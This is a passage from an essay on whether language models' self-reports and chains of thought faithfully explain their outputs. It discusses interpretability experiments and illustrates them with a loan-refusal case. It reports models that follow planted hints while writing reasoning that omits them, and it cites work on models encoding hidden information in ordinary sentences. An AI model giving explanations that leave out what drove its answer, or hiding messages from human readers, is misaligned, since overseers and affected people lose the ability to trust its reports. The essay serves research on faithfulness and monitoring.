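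A model might get the right figures by imagining a few choices and working out what it would prefer, as an attentive friend might. It would then not meet Lindsey's conditions for introspection in any interesting way. This matters less for faithfulness, because an applicant who wants to know what counted against her can use an accurate report however the model arrived at it.

### The part of a model's states that it can report

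In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues proposed an explanation for why models can report some of their internal states and not others. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated which internal pattern makes the model more likely to output that word, now or later, averaged over a thousand texts. Only a few of these patterns are strongly active at any moment. The patterns make up a small part of the model's internal state, and the model's reports seem to come from that part.

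In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for soccer was active before the model answered "Soccer", and when they replaced it with the pattern for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". They also split the model's representation of a concept into a reportable part and the rest. The reportable part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation. Yet replacing it alone put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they replaced everything else at the same total strength.

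A second experiment shows that a model's report can differ from what it does. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the reportable pattern for Spanish with the one for French. When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. Something else in the model controlled the language it wrote in, and its report was not based on that.

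This may help explain the addition example. When Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the reportable patterns for 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in that order. A model might therefore be able to report correctly that it reached 21 first, but have no access to how it added 4 and 17. If asked how it added them, it will most likely describe the school method.

The patterns a model can report are also used in some of its reasoning. To complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model must first get from webs to spiders. Replacing the unspoken "spider" with "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, such replacements produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5. So when a model has to combine several steps, the considerations it could report often help produce its answer. This makes a faithful explanation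 possible, though Young's results show that a model may still leave out what it could have reported.

The method only covers concepts that correspond to a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues describe the picture it gives as approximate and incomplete. Chalmers would like a log of everything that influenced a model, which this method cannot provide. Much of this work comes from Anthropic researchers studying the company's own models, whose weights outsiders cannot examine, so repeating the experiments on open models is especially important.

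### Whether a chain of thought explains anything

The title of a 2025 paper, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, sums up one reading of this evidence. If a model can follow a hint and then write several paragraphs that never mention it, a reader cannot assume the paragraphs explain the answer. They may be a plausible argument of the kind the model would have written for whatever answer it gave.

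*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to look at option D again and find a reason that decides its answer. Similarly, a low score might lead a loan officer to check Lucie's file and find unpaid loans. The model's chain of thought would then leave out what made it look again without misstating the reason for its answer.

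To find out whether this happened, researchers can move the hint to another option, much as Lindsey and colleagues did with the cosine. If the model argues just as confidently for whichever option is hinted, its arguments do not determine its answers. The reply therefore shows that a low disclosure rate is not enough to establish that a model is unfaithful, but it does not show that any particular model is faithful.

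Another reply is that written reasoning can be informative even if it is not a complete record. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, defended this view in 2025, as Young reports. The case for it is strongest when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing. To follow the professor, a model only has to copy one letter, so the hint can do its work without appearing in the text. But suppose a model cannot multiply 4,871 by 936 in a single step. It may write

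4,871 × 900 = 4,383,900
4,871 × 36 = 175,356
4,383,900 + 175,356 = 4,559,256.

Here the model needs the first two results to get the third, and it stores them in the text. Researchers can check this by changing 175,356 to 175,256 before the model writes the last line. If the model then gives 4,559,156, it was using the written figure. If it still gives the correct total, it got the answer some other way.

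Young describes work by Tamera Lanham and colleagues, who cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them and found that the answers depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others. In a more recent study that he cites, Boppana and colleagues found that models often reach an answer early but keep producing text that reads as if the answer were still undecided. Developers also report changes in how far people can rely on chains of thought.

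Even when a model needs the text it writes, it may not use that text in the way a reader would understand it. Roger and Greenblatt showed that a model can encode information in ordinary-looking sentences without a human reader noticing. This is unlikely in the multiplication, because changing a digit has the effect we would expect from the digit's usual meaning. It is much harder to say what to change in a sentence such as "the applicant seems unreliable", and what effect the change should have.

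### Checking the reason for one refusal

Suppose Lucie's bank replaces its scorer with a language model that writes a reason for each refusal. Hers mentions only her debts, but she suspects that her postcode counted against her. Tests on other applicants can show how much the omission should lower her suspicion. If the postcode affects 200 of every 1,000 refusals, and the written reasons mention it in 70 per cent of those cases and in no others, then they mention it in 140 cases and omit it in 860, including 60 where it mattered. So the probability that it mattered in Lucie's case falls from 20 per cent to 60 ÷ 860, or about 7 per cent. If the reasons mentioned it in 25 per cent of the 200 cases, the probability would fall only to 150 ÷ 950, or about 16 per cent.

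She can therefore assess the stated reason more or less well, and the bank can help her assess it better by rerunning her application with another postcode. Researchers who find that a stated reason is unfaithful have already assessed it, and they have done so for thousands of answers from networks with billions of weights. If "knowing what produced an output" means knowing some of its causes, step 3 of the argument from opacity is false, because the researchers know some of them. If it means knowing the whole process, step 2 is false, because the researchers assessed the stated reasons without knowing it.

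Faithfulness is harder to establish than unfaithfulness. One unmentioned influence shows that an explanation is incomplete, but no number of successful checks can rule out every other influence. In the hint tests, the researchers planted the influence themselves, so they knew what to look for, whereas Lucie's bank would first have to suspect the right one.

A faithful explanation may also reveal a bad reason. If the chain of thought showed that a model had relied on a stolen answer key, a reader could reject its answer on that ground.
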